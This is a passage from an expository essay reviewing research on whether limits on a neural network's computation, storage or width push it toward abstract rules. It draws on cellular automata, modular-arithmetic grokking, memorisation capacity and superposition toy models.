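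The main experiment used rule 54 over 64 steps. Finzi and colleagues ran each random row for 1,000 steps to get past the uninteresting early behaviour, then used the result as a starting state. One kind of network predicted the final row directly. The other, which they call looped, wrote out intermediate rows first and could use each row to predict the next. The looped networks had 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages, and with 16, each stage covered four steps of the automaton. The networks had widths from 16 to 128 and between 1 and 32 layers.

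To measure program length, Finzi and colleagues did not count weights but estimated how much information training put into the network. They trained a "student" network on examples generated by a "teacher" network, which had itself learned from the real data. Each example adds roughly the number of bits by which the student's predictions differ from the teacher's, and the sum is the estimated program length. The time limit is the total number of arithmetic operations, approximately

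6ND + 2N𝒟,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of cells or other symbols used in training, and 𝒟 is the number in the test data. The first term is the cost of training and the second is the cost of prediction. For each compute budget, they looked for the network with the shortest total description of 100 million final-row cells. The looped networks' intermediate rows counted towards both the computation and the description length.

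At small budgets, the direct network had the shorter description. As the budget grew, its description length fell and its epiplexity rose. Above a threshold budget, the looped network with 16 stages had the shorter description, and both the best description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Networks with 2, 4 or 8 stages never beat the direct one. Finzi and colleagues think writing out the extra rows adds more work than it saves when each stage has to cover eight or more steps.

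The evidence for all this is limited to losses, description lengths and operation counts. Finzi and colleagues infer that the looped network found the short cell rule and applied it repeatedly, and that below the threshold it lacked the computation to do so. They also infer that the direct network learned more and more kinds of moving pattern and how they collide, but they do not report looking for these patterns inside the network. Its extra information might include statistical regularities that match no recognisable object. One could test this by moving a single pattern along the starting row and checking whether the same activations move with it.

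The two networks also differ in more than the number of steps. Only the looped network was trained on the intermediate rows, so it had extra guidance as well as extra computation. The budget also includes training, so a network below the threshold may have had too little training rather than too few steps per prediction.

*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024) gives more direct evidence that the number of sequential steps a network can compute matters. It reports that accuracy fell sharply when transformers had to predict two or more time steps ahead. The decline persisted under a training method that gave them room for the intermediate states, but adding layers helped, which suggests that they had too few layers to apply the rule several times in succession. Predicting one, two, three and four steps ahead took about 2, 4, 7 and 10 layers.

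If each additional step requires three more layers, a network would need about 190 layers to predict 64 steps directly, six times as many as Finzi and colleagues' deepest network had. It would need only 10 to predict four steps, as each of the 16 stages did. This is a rough extrapolation between two different experiments, but it fits their explanation.

### Fewer steps without more abstraction

A network with too few computational steps may fail. According to *Beyond Memorization* (2025), networks with four layers could predict a cellular automaton one step ahead, but the accuracy of most fell sharply at two or more. Training them to write out the intermediate steps gave nearly perfect accuracy up to four steps ahead. These networks needed a way to carry out the low-level calculation and did not make up for the missing steps with higher-level concepts.

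Some ways to save steps involve no new concepts. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied finite-state automata, which are different from cellular automata. A finite-state automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A simple one keeps track of whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s. Following it through 1,024 symbols takes 1,024 steps, but combining the symbols in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, gives the same answer in ten rounds.

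Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can represent a shortcut of this kind for any finite-state automaton, using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with sequence length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. In their experiments, transformers learned such shortcuts through ordinary training, but the shortcuts were brittle. The odd-or-even shortcut still depends on every symbol, so it is no more abstract than the slow method.

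### A longer program for fewer steps

A lookup table illustrates the trade-off between program length and number of steps. In an elementary cellular automaton, the state of N neighbouring cells after N steps depends on 3N cells in the starting row. A table with the answer for every combination of those cells takes 2³ᴺ × N bits. For N = 1, this is the eight-bit rule itself, but the table grows to 16,384 bits for N = 4 and about 10.7 billion for N = 10. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that a short program can generate the whole table by running the original rule. One can therefore store the eight-bit rule and run it for N steps, or store the full table and look up the answer directly.

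The table is long but not abstract, because it keeps every cell. A catalogue of gliders and collisions takes more bits than the cell rule but far fewer than the table, because one entry covers a glider anywhere on the grid.

Finzi and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff in chess. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, plays better than any human without this exhaustive search, but its networks contain tens of millions of parameters.

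In these examples, the high-level solution is the longer program. It saves steps and costs storage, so a shortage of parameters and a shortage of steps push a learner in opposite directions. A network with few parameters and many steps has reason to apply the short rule repeatedly. One with many parameters and few steps has reason to learn patterns, while one that is short of both may predict badly whatever it does. (Whether a network with little storage memorises its training examples or learns a rule is a separate question.)

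The original claim does not distinguish between a shortage of storage and a shortage of steps. Adding layers to a network usually increases both, so the argument from limited capacity is not enough to predict whether the network will shift toward simulating the parts or learning the patterns. It does lead to different predictions for designs that separate storage from steps. A mixture-of-experts network has large storage, so it should rely more on learned patterns, while a network that runs the same layer repeatedly should be better able to simulate the parts.

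### When a higher-level rule exists

The time-limited observer of the Game of Life is lucky that it contains gliders. A system might have no regular large-scale behaviour to learn. Israeli and Goldenfeld investigated when a cellular automaton has an exact higher-level rule. They divide the row into groups of N cells, replace each group with a single summary value, and look for a new rule that predicts the summaries. If a is the row, f the original rule, Q the summary and g the new rule, they require

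Q(fᴺ(a)) = g(Q(a)) for every starting row a.

Running the automaton for N steps and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and applying the new rule once.

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road. A 1 is a car, which moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only whether each pair held zero, one or two cars. A new rule that uses these three values predicts where there will be empty road, moving traffic and jams, without tracking individual cars.

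Some of the detail that a summary leaves out has no lasting effect on the automaton, while other detail affects later cells but not later summaries. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and recorded only whether all three were 1. These summaries follow a rule of their own, in which a group stays full only if both of its neighbours are also full, so full regions shrink steadily from their edges. Changing a cell in a group that is not full can alter more and more of the original row over time, but the summaries stay exactly the same as long as the change does not fill the group.

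Israeli and Goldenfeld found higher-level rules for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. Some of these rules are trivial. For example, rule 110 can carry out any computation, but one of its higher-level rules shows only that a certain five-cell pattern never appears after the start. The 16 failures included rule 30, in which Finzi and colleagues' transformers also found no structure. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect they lacked the computing power to search large enough groups of cells. Their numerical experiments suggest that almost every cellular automaton has a higher-level rule at some scale, but they could not prove it. Many automata had several valid higher-level rules, and an observer can choose among those according to interest, though which rules are valid depends only on the automaton.

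These higher-level rules need not be longer than the originals. Rule 146 and its replacement take eight bits each, and describing the summary takes another eight. The new rule can be this short because it never recovers the detail that the summary leaves out. Finzi and colleagues scored their networks on every cell of the final row, so a network that used patterns still had to recover as much detail as possible. A learner that only needs to locate the traffic jams can use a short program and also save steps. As with the four animals and one bit, the most useful level depends on the task.

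### Why natural data may behave differently

Finzi and colleagues think the fall in epiplexity with rule 54 is uncommon, because observers seldom have enough computation to use the simple underlying program. On natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure. In principle, a program might reproduce photographs or text by simulating the laws of physics, but they think no physical observer could ever run it.

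They also estimated how epiplexity grows with computation, assuming that prediction error falls with network size and data as researchers usually observe. For language data at relatively small computation budgets, epiplexity grows as the budget to the power 0.19, so a thousandfold increase in computation gives about 3.7 times as much epiplexity. For a dataset of fixed size, epiplexity eventually levels off as computation increases.

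In one experiment, networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters were trained on two versions of the same chess game records. One version gave the moves and then the final position. The other gave the final position first, which is harder because the network has to work out how the game might have reached it. At small compute budgets, the two versions had the same epiplexity, probably because the networks learned only surface statistics. At larger budgets, the harder version had higher epiplexity.

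Finzi and colleagues then further trained networks with 10 million parameters on other chess tasks. Those that had first learned from the harder version did about as well as the others on puzzles and were better at judging which side was ahead. This suggests that they had learned more about chess positions in general. If so, extra computation moved them away from surface detail, the opposite of what the original claim predicts.

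Epiplexity measures how much structure a network has learned, regardless of how abstract that structure is. When epiplexity grows on text or images, the network could be learning concepts that are more general or a larger number of specific ones. The rule 54 networks' epiplexity also rose with computation until they reached the threshold, so steady growth on natural data doesn't rule out a simpler low-level solution with far more computation.

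## Limited storage: memorising the examples or learning the rule

The original claim sounds most convincing when it is about storage, because a rule usually takes fewer bits to store than the answers it produces. A network without room to store the answers to its training examples has to find the rule or fail, while a larger network can memorise them. Researchers can test this by measuring how much a network stores and choosing tasks with a known rule. Their experiments confirm that some networks too small to memorise their data learn the rule, but many networks with plenty of room also learn it, often before they could have memorised the answers.

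### Measuring storage in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate what a language model knows about its particular training texts from what it knows about language in general. They call the former "unintended memorisation". Their definition compares the trained model, θ̂, with a reference model, θ, that stands in for general knowledge. For a text x,

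mem(x) = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂),

where H(x | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of x for someone who has the reference model, and H(x | θ, θ̂) is the length for someone who has both models. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so Morris and colleagues estimate them from the probabilities that the models assign to the text. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻¹⁵⁰, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the reference model predicts the sentence at least as well, the trained model has memorised nothing by this measure, even if it can produce the sentence perfectly.

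Morris and colleagues measured storage capacity by training models on random sequences of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, usually words or parts of words. They drew each token at random from a list of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. The models used the GPT-2 design, with one to eight layers and roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and trained for a million steps on datasets of increasing size. The researchers repeated each combination of model and dataset size with five random seeds, which set the starting weights and the choice of data.

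The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the amount they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 random sequences. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models did not use most of the extra bits to store data. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

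### Training on more text than a model can store

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text from the web, cut into sequences of 64 tokens with duplicates removed. Here the reference was the model that predicted new text best, which could be much larger than the model being tested. As they enlarged the training set for a model of a given size, unintended memorisation rose at first, then fell as the model began to generalise. The error on new text grew as the dataset approached the model's storage capacity and dropped rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Researchers call this pattern, in which the error falls, rises and falls again, double descent.

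Morris and colleagues offer one explanation that restates the original claim in terms of storage. When a model can no longer memorise each text separately, it has to save space by storing information that several texts share, and this information also applies to new texts. Their results fit this explanation well. However, the error on new text does not measure how abstract the shared information is, because learning common spellings and word pairs would reduce the error, as would learning grammar.

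Language models in practical use are usually far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of the text. A model a hundred times larger could hold only about a twentieth. Large models can recite some passages word for word, and compressing the text would narrow the gap, but by this measure neither model has room for all of it. The choice between memorising everything and learning a rule is therefore easier to study in small tasks, where some networks have room for all the answers and others do not.

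### One task at many sizes

Song and Ye (2026) make the closest comparison of this kind in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They trained transformers on division in modular arithmetic, which works like counting on a clock face with p hours, where p is a prime number. With p = 7, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained the networks on half of all possible pairs of numbers and tested them on the other half. Every network in the main experiment had two layers and the same training settings, and only the width varied, from 20 to 1,000. Separate storage measurements used networks as narrow as 10. Song and Ye ran each combination of width and prime with ten random seeds.

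Memorising n answers takes

K = n log₂(p + 2) bits,

because the network chooses each answer from p numbers and two other symbols, the division and equals signs. Song and Ye call K the dataset complexity. It is the cost of storing the answers as if they were random, so it ignores the rule that would make them much cheaper to describe.

Using random data, as Morris and colleagues did, Song and Ye found that their networks stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. This is less than a quarter of the figure for the GPT-2 models, probably in part because Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which switches off some activations at random, and for a much shorter time. Bits per parameter therefore depend on the training procedure as well as on the network. The capacity fraction is the share of a network's storage that the answers would fill:

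f = K / (0.785 P),

where P is the parameter count. Above f = 1, the network should not be able to memorise all the answers.

Song and Ye also measured two times in epochs (passes through the training data). The memorisation time is how long a network takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random data with the same complexity as the division problems. The generalisation time is how long it takes to reach 99% accuracy on unseen division problems.

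### The case of p = 113

There are 113 × 112 = 12,656 division problems when p = 113, because the divisor cannot be zero. Half of them, 6,328, form the training set. Each answer takes log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits, so the dataset complexity is about 43,300 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise the training set, which corresponds to a width of 38.

A network with just enough room would memorise extremely slowly. Across ten primes, Song and Ye found that the memorisation time depended almost entirely on the capacity fraction, and was approximately

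12.068 × exp(11.109 f) epochs

for f between 0.018 and 0.513. This gives about 3,100 epochs when the answers would fill half of the network's storage and 37 when they would fill a tenth. Song and Ye also trained a few networks on random data for up to 30,000 epochs, six times the usual limit. The table compares the formula with these and other individual runs for p = 113.

| Width | Parameters | Capacity fraction | Epochs from the formula | Epochs measured |
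|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 1,543,752 | 0.04 | 18 | 17 (average of two runs) |
| 64 | 146,112 | 0.38 | 800 | 814 (average of two runs) |
| 56 | 113,512 | 0.49 | 2,700 | 10,416 and 11,724 |
| 52 | 98,748 | 0.56 | outside the fitted range | not reached in 30,000 |

The formula's prediction is too low at width 56 because Song and Ye fitted it only to runs that finished within 5,000 epochs, which left out the slowest. These networks needed more than twice the theoretical minimum storage to memorise the answers in a reasonable time.

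### Learning the rule before memorising the answers

Song and Ye found three patterns of learning as the networks grew. The smallest networks underfitted, doing poorly on both the training problems and new ones. Medium-sized networks generalised immediately, reaching high accuracy on new problems no later than on the training problems. The largest networks showed grokking, meaning they fitted the training problems first and generalised only afterwards.

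For several primes, the smallest networks to master the task had slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed to memorise the answers. They had learned a more compact solution than the list of answers, as the original claim predicts for a learner with limited storage.

Grokking begins at a larger network size than memorising requires, so the original claim is not the whole explanation. For p = 107, storing the answers takes about 49,000 parameters, but at width 62, with about 137,000 parameters, at least one of the ten runs still generalised without any delay. At width 64, all ten runs showed a delay, the shortest lasting one epoch.

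Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising the examples and learning the rule. A network large enough to store the answers still needs time to do so, and it may learn the rule first. For p = 113 and width 56, their fitted law for the generalisation time gives about 230 epochs, while memorising the same amount of random data took over 10,000. As networks grow, both times fall, but memorisation time falls faster. Beyond some size, the network can memorise the examples before it learns the rule, and grokking appears.

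So the size of a network affected which solution it found first, but the larger networks also usually learned the rule, and in fewer epochs. The generalisation time fell roughly as P⁻¹·¹¹, where P is the parameter count, so doubling P cut it by slightly more than half. Doubling P also roughly doubles the computation per epoch, so the total computation was nearly the same. Song and Ye did not tune the step size separately for each width, which weakens the comparison.

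Song and Ye's definition of grokking is also broad. They count a network size as consistently grokking if every run has some delay, even a single epoch. In the cases they checked with repeated runs, the shortest delay at each size was between 0 and 16 epochs. The average delay was often longer, but many of these networks spent little time relying on memorised answers alone.

### How well the race predicts grokking

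The model size at which the memorisation and generalisation times are equal predicted the order in which the ten primes began to show grokking almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.988. It also predicted the size at which grokking began better than storage capacity alone did, but its predictions were consistently too high. Grokking typically began with 32% fewer parameters than predicted. The predicted and observed sizes are not independent, because Song and Ye took both the generalisation time and the delay from the same accuracy records.

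The fitted laws also imply that grokking should disappear in larger tasks. The number of answers grows roughly with the square of the prime p, so memorising them quickly takes a much larger network, which also learns the rule quickly. Above a critical p of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), the laws predict that no network of any size memorises the answers before it learns the rule.

Song and Ye tested this on primes up to 199. They found fewer network sizes with consistent grokking as p increased. There were still three at 173 and one each at 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. At p = 197, one size came close, with eight of ten runs showing a delay of one or two epochs. When Song and Ye measured the two times directly instead of extrapolating, they found that the times were equal at some network size for all six primes they tested between 173 and 197, although the laws implied that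 this should not happen. The general trend holds, but the critical prime is only approximate.

Changing the amount of data gives better support for the idea of a race between memorising the examples and learning the rule. With p = 197, Song and Ye found no consistent grokking when they trained on half of the problems. It returned when they trained on 40% or less, which left less to memorise.

The race is less well tested outside these settings. When Song and Ye varied the depth, they could locate both the predicted and the observed starting size in only 2 of 25 cases. Changing weight decay and other training settings altered the gap between the two sizes, so the prediction needs adjusting for each training procedure. Nobody knows whether the same race takes place when networks learn language, because there is no good measure of generalisation time there.

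### Why networks move from memorising to the rule

The race explains why a network may learn the rule first, but not why a network that has already memorised its training data, and so has perfect training accuracy, later learns the rule. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay. They assume the network contains two circuits, or groups of weights that each do a particular job. One memorises the examples and the other computes the rule. The memorising circuit forms quickly, but the rule circuit needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Since weight decay penalises large weights, training gradually makes the network rely more on the rule circuit.

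Whether memorising or the rule takes less weight depends on the amount of data. Each additional example adds to the weight needed for memorising, while the rule needs the same weight however many examples there are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule needs 1,000 units of weight and memorising needs 0.4 units per example. Memorising then takes less weight than the rule with 2,000 examples (800 units) but more with 4,000 (1,600 units). The two need equal weight at the critical dataset size, which is 2,500 examples in this case.

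Varma and colleagues derived two new predictions from this. A network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on a dataset well below the critical size, which they call ungrokking. A network trained on a dataset near the critical size should generalise late and only partly, which they call semi-grokking. They observed both effects in experiments. This is strong evidence, because we would expect neither effect if a network kept improving with more training.

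Weight decay works somewhat like the penalty on information in Genewein and Braun's model of decision-making. The network has room to memorise the examples or learn the rule, but weight decay penalises memorising more. A large network can therefore be under pressure to learn a general rule even when it has enough storage, which the original claim overlooks.

Later results partly support this account. In 400 runs with p = 113, Song and Ye found that raising weight decay tenfold cut the time to generalise to roughly a third. But with weight decay switched off, they still found network sizes at which every run generalised after a delay, although dropout remained on and may have had an effect similar to weight decay's. Other explanations of the delay do not rely on weight decay. Kumar and colleagues, whom Song and Ye cite, trace it to networks that start in the lazy regime and change their internal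 features only later.

### When medium-sized networks do worst

Varma and colleagues' account concerns the amount of data, and Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended it to networks of different sizes in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They trained one-layer transformers on modular addition with p = 113 and repeated most experiments with 11 random seeds. Larger networks could memorise more random answers and needed fewer examples to learn the rule. A network of width 64 reached nearly perfect accuracy on new sums after training on 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000.

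This is evidence for the rival claim, because the larger network learned the general rule from the same examples and the smaller network did not. The smaller network had enough storage to memorise all 3,000 answers and mostly did so.

The effect of size also depended on the number of examples. With 2,600, accuracy on new sums first rose with width, then fell to zero for widths between 24 and 40, and then rose again. With 3,000, accuracy only dipped between widths 28 and 36. With 4,000 or 5,000, it rose steadily with width. Huang and colleagues explain the dip by comparing the size of the dataset with the number of examples a network can memorise and with the critical dataset size, above which learning the rule is more efficient than memorising. A medium-sized network can memorise all 2,600 examples, but 2,600 is below its critical dataset size.

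This also explains why the original claim and its rival can both appear correct. Comparing widths 16 and 32 on 2,600 examples would suggest that extra storage leads to memorising, while comparing widths 32 and 64 on 3,000 examples would suggest that it leads to learning the rule. In the decision-tree experiment that Curth and colleagues re-examined, the meaning of "size" changed partway along the graph. That does not explain the dip here, because Huang and colleagues varied only the width in these experiments.

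Small and large networks seem to learn the rule for different reasons. Huang and colleagues trained a network of width 8 on 3,000 examples, more than it could memorise. In some runs, it memorised part of the data, stopped improving for a while, and then began to generalise, which raised its accuracy on both the training sums and new ones. Its weights grew as it generalised. In a network of width 64, which had already memorised all the examples, the weights shrank as the rule took over. The small network learned the rule because it could not otherwise reduce its training error, as the original claim says, while the large one learned it because the rule needed smaller weights. But the small network's success was partial and varied between runs, so limiting storage is not a reliable way to make a network learn a general rule.

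Huang and colleagues also mixed 3,000 modular sums with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems whose random answers the networks had to memorise. Networks then learned to add new numbers only when they were about 1,570 times larger than a network that could learn addition when it was the only task. Huang and colleagues think a network needs spare storage before it can learn a rule alongside arbitrary facts. If so, a shortage of storage would hinder abstraction.

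If storage were the obstacle, doubling the number of random answers should have increased the size that the networks needed, but that size hardly changed. The larger networks were also deeper, with up to eight layers, so extra computation may have helped. However, Huang and colleagues found that giving the two tasks separate parameters reduced the size needed, which suggests that the tasks interfered with each other.

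### The clock and the pizza

Accuracy on new problems shows that a network has learned a general method, but not which one. Nanda and colleagues found that some networks trained on modular addition place the numbers around a circle and add their angles, like hours on a clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later found, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that other networks trained on the same task use a different method, called the pizza algorithm.

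Both methods represent a number a by the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points to obtain the angle w(a + b). It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 3 and 5 lie at 90° and 150°, so the point halfway between them lies at 120°. Doubling that angle gives 240°, or 8 o'clock, which is the sum. The point halfway between 9 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, at 300°, and doubling this gives 600°, which is also 8 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to recognise the line. The score is

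|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, such as 5 and 11, the midpoint is at the centre and so has no direction. A network can make up for this by using several values of k, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Both algorithms work for pairs the network has never seen, so both are more general than a list of answers. The clock algorithm is slightly more abstract in the sense that it ignores more details. Its scores depend only on the sum of the two numbers, while the pizza algorithm's scores also depend on their difference, which is irrelevant to the answer.

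Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the starting weights or to the design and training settings could lead a network to learn a different algorithm from the same examples. Some networks used several algorithms at once. Comparing networks of different sizes by accuracy alone could therefore miss a change of algorithm.

Song and Ye examined ten of their trained division networks, all of width 128 and with far more storage than the answers required. They put the numbers in an order that turns division into subtraction, as logarithms do, and then looked for regular waves in the output weights. Each network relied mainly on four to nine frequencies. Removing these reduced the median accuracy from 99.5% to 53.4%, while removing the same number of other frequencies made almost no difference. Keeping only the main frequencies left the accuracy at 94.0%. The networks had therefore learned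 a compact periodic solution even though they had ample room to memorise. The tests combined training problems with new ones, so some of the accuracy that remained after removing the main frequencies may have come from memorised answers.

### When more data slows learning

Adding training examples makes memorising harder, but it can also slow the learning of a rule. Lee and No (2026) found this in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, where they gave transformers two strings of five letters and trained them to fill in a six-by-six table of scores, which biologists use to align DNA sequences. Each entry follows from its neighbours by a fixed rule. They varied the number of training examples from 200 to 100,000 and counted the weight updates a network needed before it could complete new tables without a mistake. Networks needed the fewest updates with an intermediate number of examples.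 With more examples than that, they still learned the rule but needed more updates.

To distinguish memorising from learning the rule, So and colleagues added four random bits to the end of each table. A network can only memorise these bits, because nothing in the input predicts them. With small datasets, the networks learned the tables and the random bits at about the same pace and did poorly on new tables. With larger datasets, they completed the tables correctly long before they had memorised the random bits. This agrees with Song and Ye's finding that networks learn the rule first when there is a lot to memorise.

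Results from early in training also complicate the idea of a race between two separate processes. Accuracy on the training tables was roughly the sum of accuracy on new tables and accuracy on the random bits. The networks seemed to be learning part of the rule and memorising individual examples at the same time, and the partial rule helped them fit the training data.

So and colleagues suggest that small datasets can help because they contain accidental patterns. They tested this with rule 90, a cellular automaton in which a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. In random rows, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the cell. In a small sample, however, one neighbour may happen to be slightly informative, which gives the network a first step towards the rule. These patterns fade as the sample grows. When So and colleagues deliberately trained networks on rows with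 too many 1s, the networks learned faster from large datasets, even though the test rows were ordinary random ones. They have not measured such patterns in the alignment task, so the explanation is less certain there.

These results seem to conflict with Song and Ye's law, in which generalisation time falls as p and the dataset grow. Much of the difference arises because the law measures time in epochs rather than updates. Between p = 97 and p = 139, it predicts about 15% fewer epochs for a network with the same parameter count. But each epoch contains about twice as many examples, so the number of updates rises by about 75%. A larger p also changes the task by adding new numbers to learn, whereas So and colleagues added examples without changing the task.

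So and colleagues compared only three network sizes on the alignment task, with four, five and six layers. All three learned fastest from an intermediate amount of data. Testing whether the best amount of data increases with storage capacity would require a wider range of sizes, with the number of layers held fixed.

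## Limited dimensions: which features a small layer or dictionary keeps

In the modular arithmetic experiments, width mattered mainly because it changed how much a network could store. Width also limits how many features a layer can represent separately. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, and a layer with m units can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If the data have more features than that, the layer must leave some out or let their directions overlap. The original claim would follow if a narrow layer always kept the most general features.

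### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to see how a layer divides its room. Such a network receives n numbers, one per feature, squeezes them into m dimensions and tries to recover the original n. Its output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, b is a set of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In each example, a feature is absent (zero) with probability S and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity, so a high S means that features are rare. Training minimises

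L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²,

summed over all features and examples. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight that the experimenters choose.

When a network has two dimensions for five features of different importance, which features it represents depends on how rare they are. If the features are always present, the network represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it represents the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represents all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

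Overlapping features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with value 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. A negative offset can cancel such small false readings. The other two features lie 144° away and receive −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero. Serious errors arise mainly when several features are present at once, which seldom happens if features are rare.

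The case of two features and one dimension is simple enough to work out by hand. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. If the network ignores the second feature and always guesses its average, the expected loss is

I₂(p/3 − p²/4).

If it stores the two features in opposite directions with no offsets, it makes mistakes only when both are present, and the expected loss is

(I₁ + I₂)p²/6.

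Suppose both features have an importance of 1. When each is present in a tenth of the examples (p = 0.1), ignoring one gives a loss of 0.031 and storing both gives 0.003. When both are always present, ignoring one gives a loss of 0.083 and storing both gives 0.333. Storing both is better when p is below 4/7. If the second feature has an importance of only 0.1, storing it is worthwhile only when p is below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of abrupt switch in trained networks as well as in their calculations, and call it a phase change.

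A narrow layer may therefore keep only the most important features, or keep all features but represent them less cleanly. The result depends on both the data and the layer's width.

### Sharing out the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget. They define the fraction of a dimension that feature i receives as

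Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

The numerator measures the length of the feature's own direction, and the denominator adds its overlap with every other feature. Each fraction lies between 0 and 1, and their sum cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In the five-feature example, a feature's fraction is 1 if it has its own dimension, 0.5 if it belongs to an opposite pair and 0.4 if it is part of the pentagon. The fractions add up to 2 in all three arrangements.

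Training should give a feature a larger fraction of a dimension until a further increase would reduce the loss no more than the same increase for another feature. Some features reduce the loss so much that they get a full dimension before reaching that point. Others reduce it so little that they get nothing, because even a small fraction of a dimension would reduce the loss more if it went to another feature. Only features between these extremes share dimensions.

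Scherlis and colleagues worked out the exact shares for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with fewer units than features. Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The shares also depend on the kurtosis k, the average fourth power of a feature scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, which is large when a feature is usually inactive. For k above 3,

Cᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)r) − 2/(k − 3),

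with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The threshold r takes whatever value makes the shares add up to the number of dimensions. For k of 3 or less, features never share, and the most important ones get a dimension each.

The following table applies the formula to four features with invented importances and k = 11.

| Dimensions | Importance 8 | Importance 4 | Importance 2 | Importance 0.5 |
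|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the layer widens, it keeps the more important features and adds less important ones. If the important features were also the general ones, a wider layer would add detail and still have every general feature the narrow layer had. The calculation therefore supports the part of the original claim that extra width makes room for detail, but not the part that it makes the network lose its general features.

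### What extra width does under superposition

Elhage and colleagues found that when all features are equally important and equally rare, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. This growth must stop once the network has learned every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines the same toy model with many features and large widths, and finds a critical width. Below it, the network represents only some of the features, and the loss depends only weakly on width. Above it, the network represents all of them, and extra dimensions reduce the interference between them, so the loss falls in inverse proportion to width.

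*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) explains this fall geometrically. In a layer of width m, the typical overlap between well-represented features is about √(1/m), so a layer four times as wide has half the overlap. The squared overlap, which determines the error, falls as 1/m. The most important features are nearly at right angles to one another, while less important ones overlap more.

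Some evidence suggests that language models behave similarly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in openly available language models, loss fell with width as a power law with exponent 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 predicted by the 1/m result. The survey presents this match as a reason to test whether interference causes the change in loss. Wider language models usually also have more parameters, which could produce a similar fall.

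If language models represent all their features at every width, a narrow model would have the same features as a wide one, only with more noise, and width would not determine the level of abstraction. But the comparison treats tokens as the features, and tokens are among the least abstract things a language model represents, so narrow models may still leave out some concepts altogether.

### Important features are not always general

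No feature in these toy models is more abstract than another. The features occur independently, and the experimenters assign their importance. A concept that people would call general has an advantage only if the task gives it one, as with the penalties for confusing birds and fish.

A small layer or dictionary should often keep general features ahead of specific ones, because a general feature is present whenever any of its special cases is. Animals, for example, appear in at least as many photographs as dogs do. If recognising either is equally useful each time it appears, "animal" reduces the loss more and should take priority.

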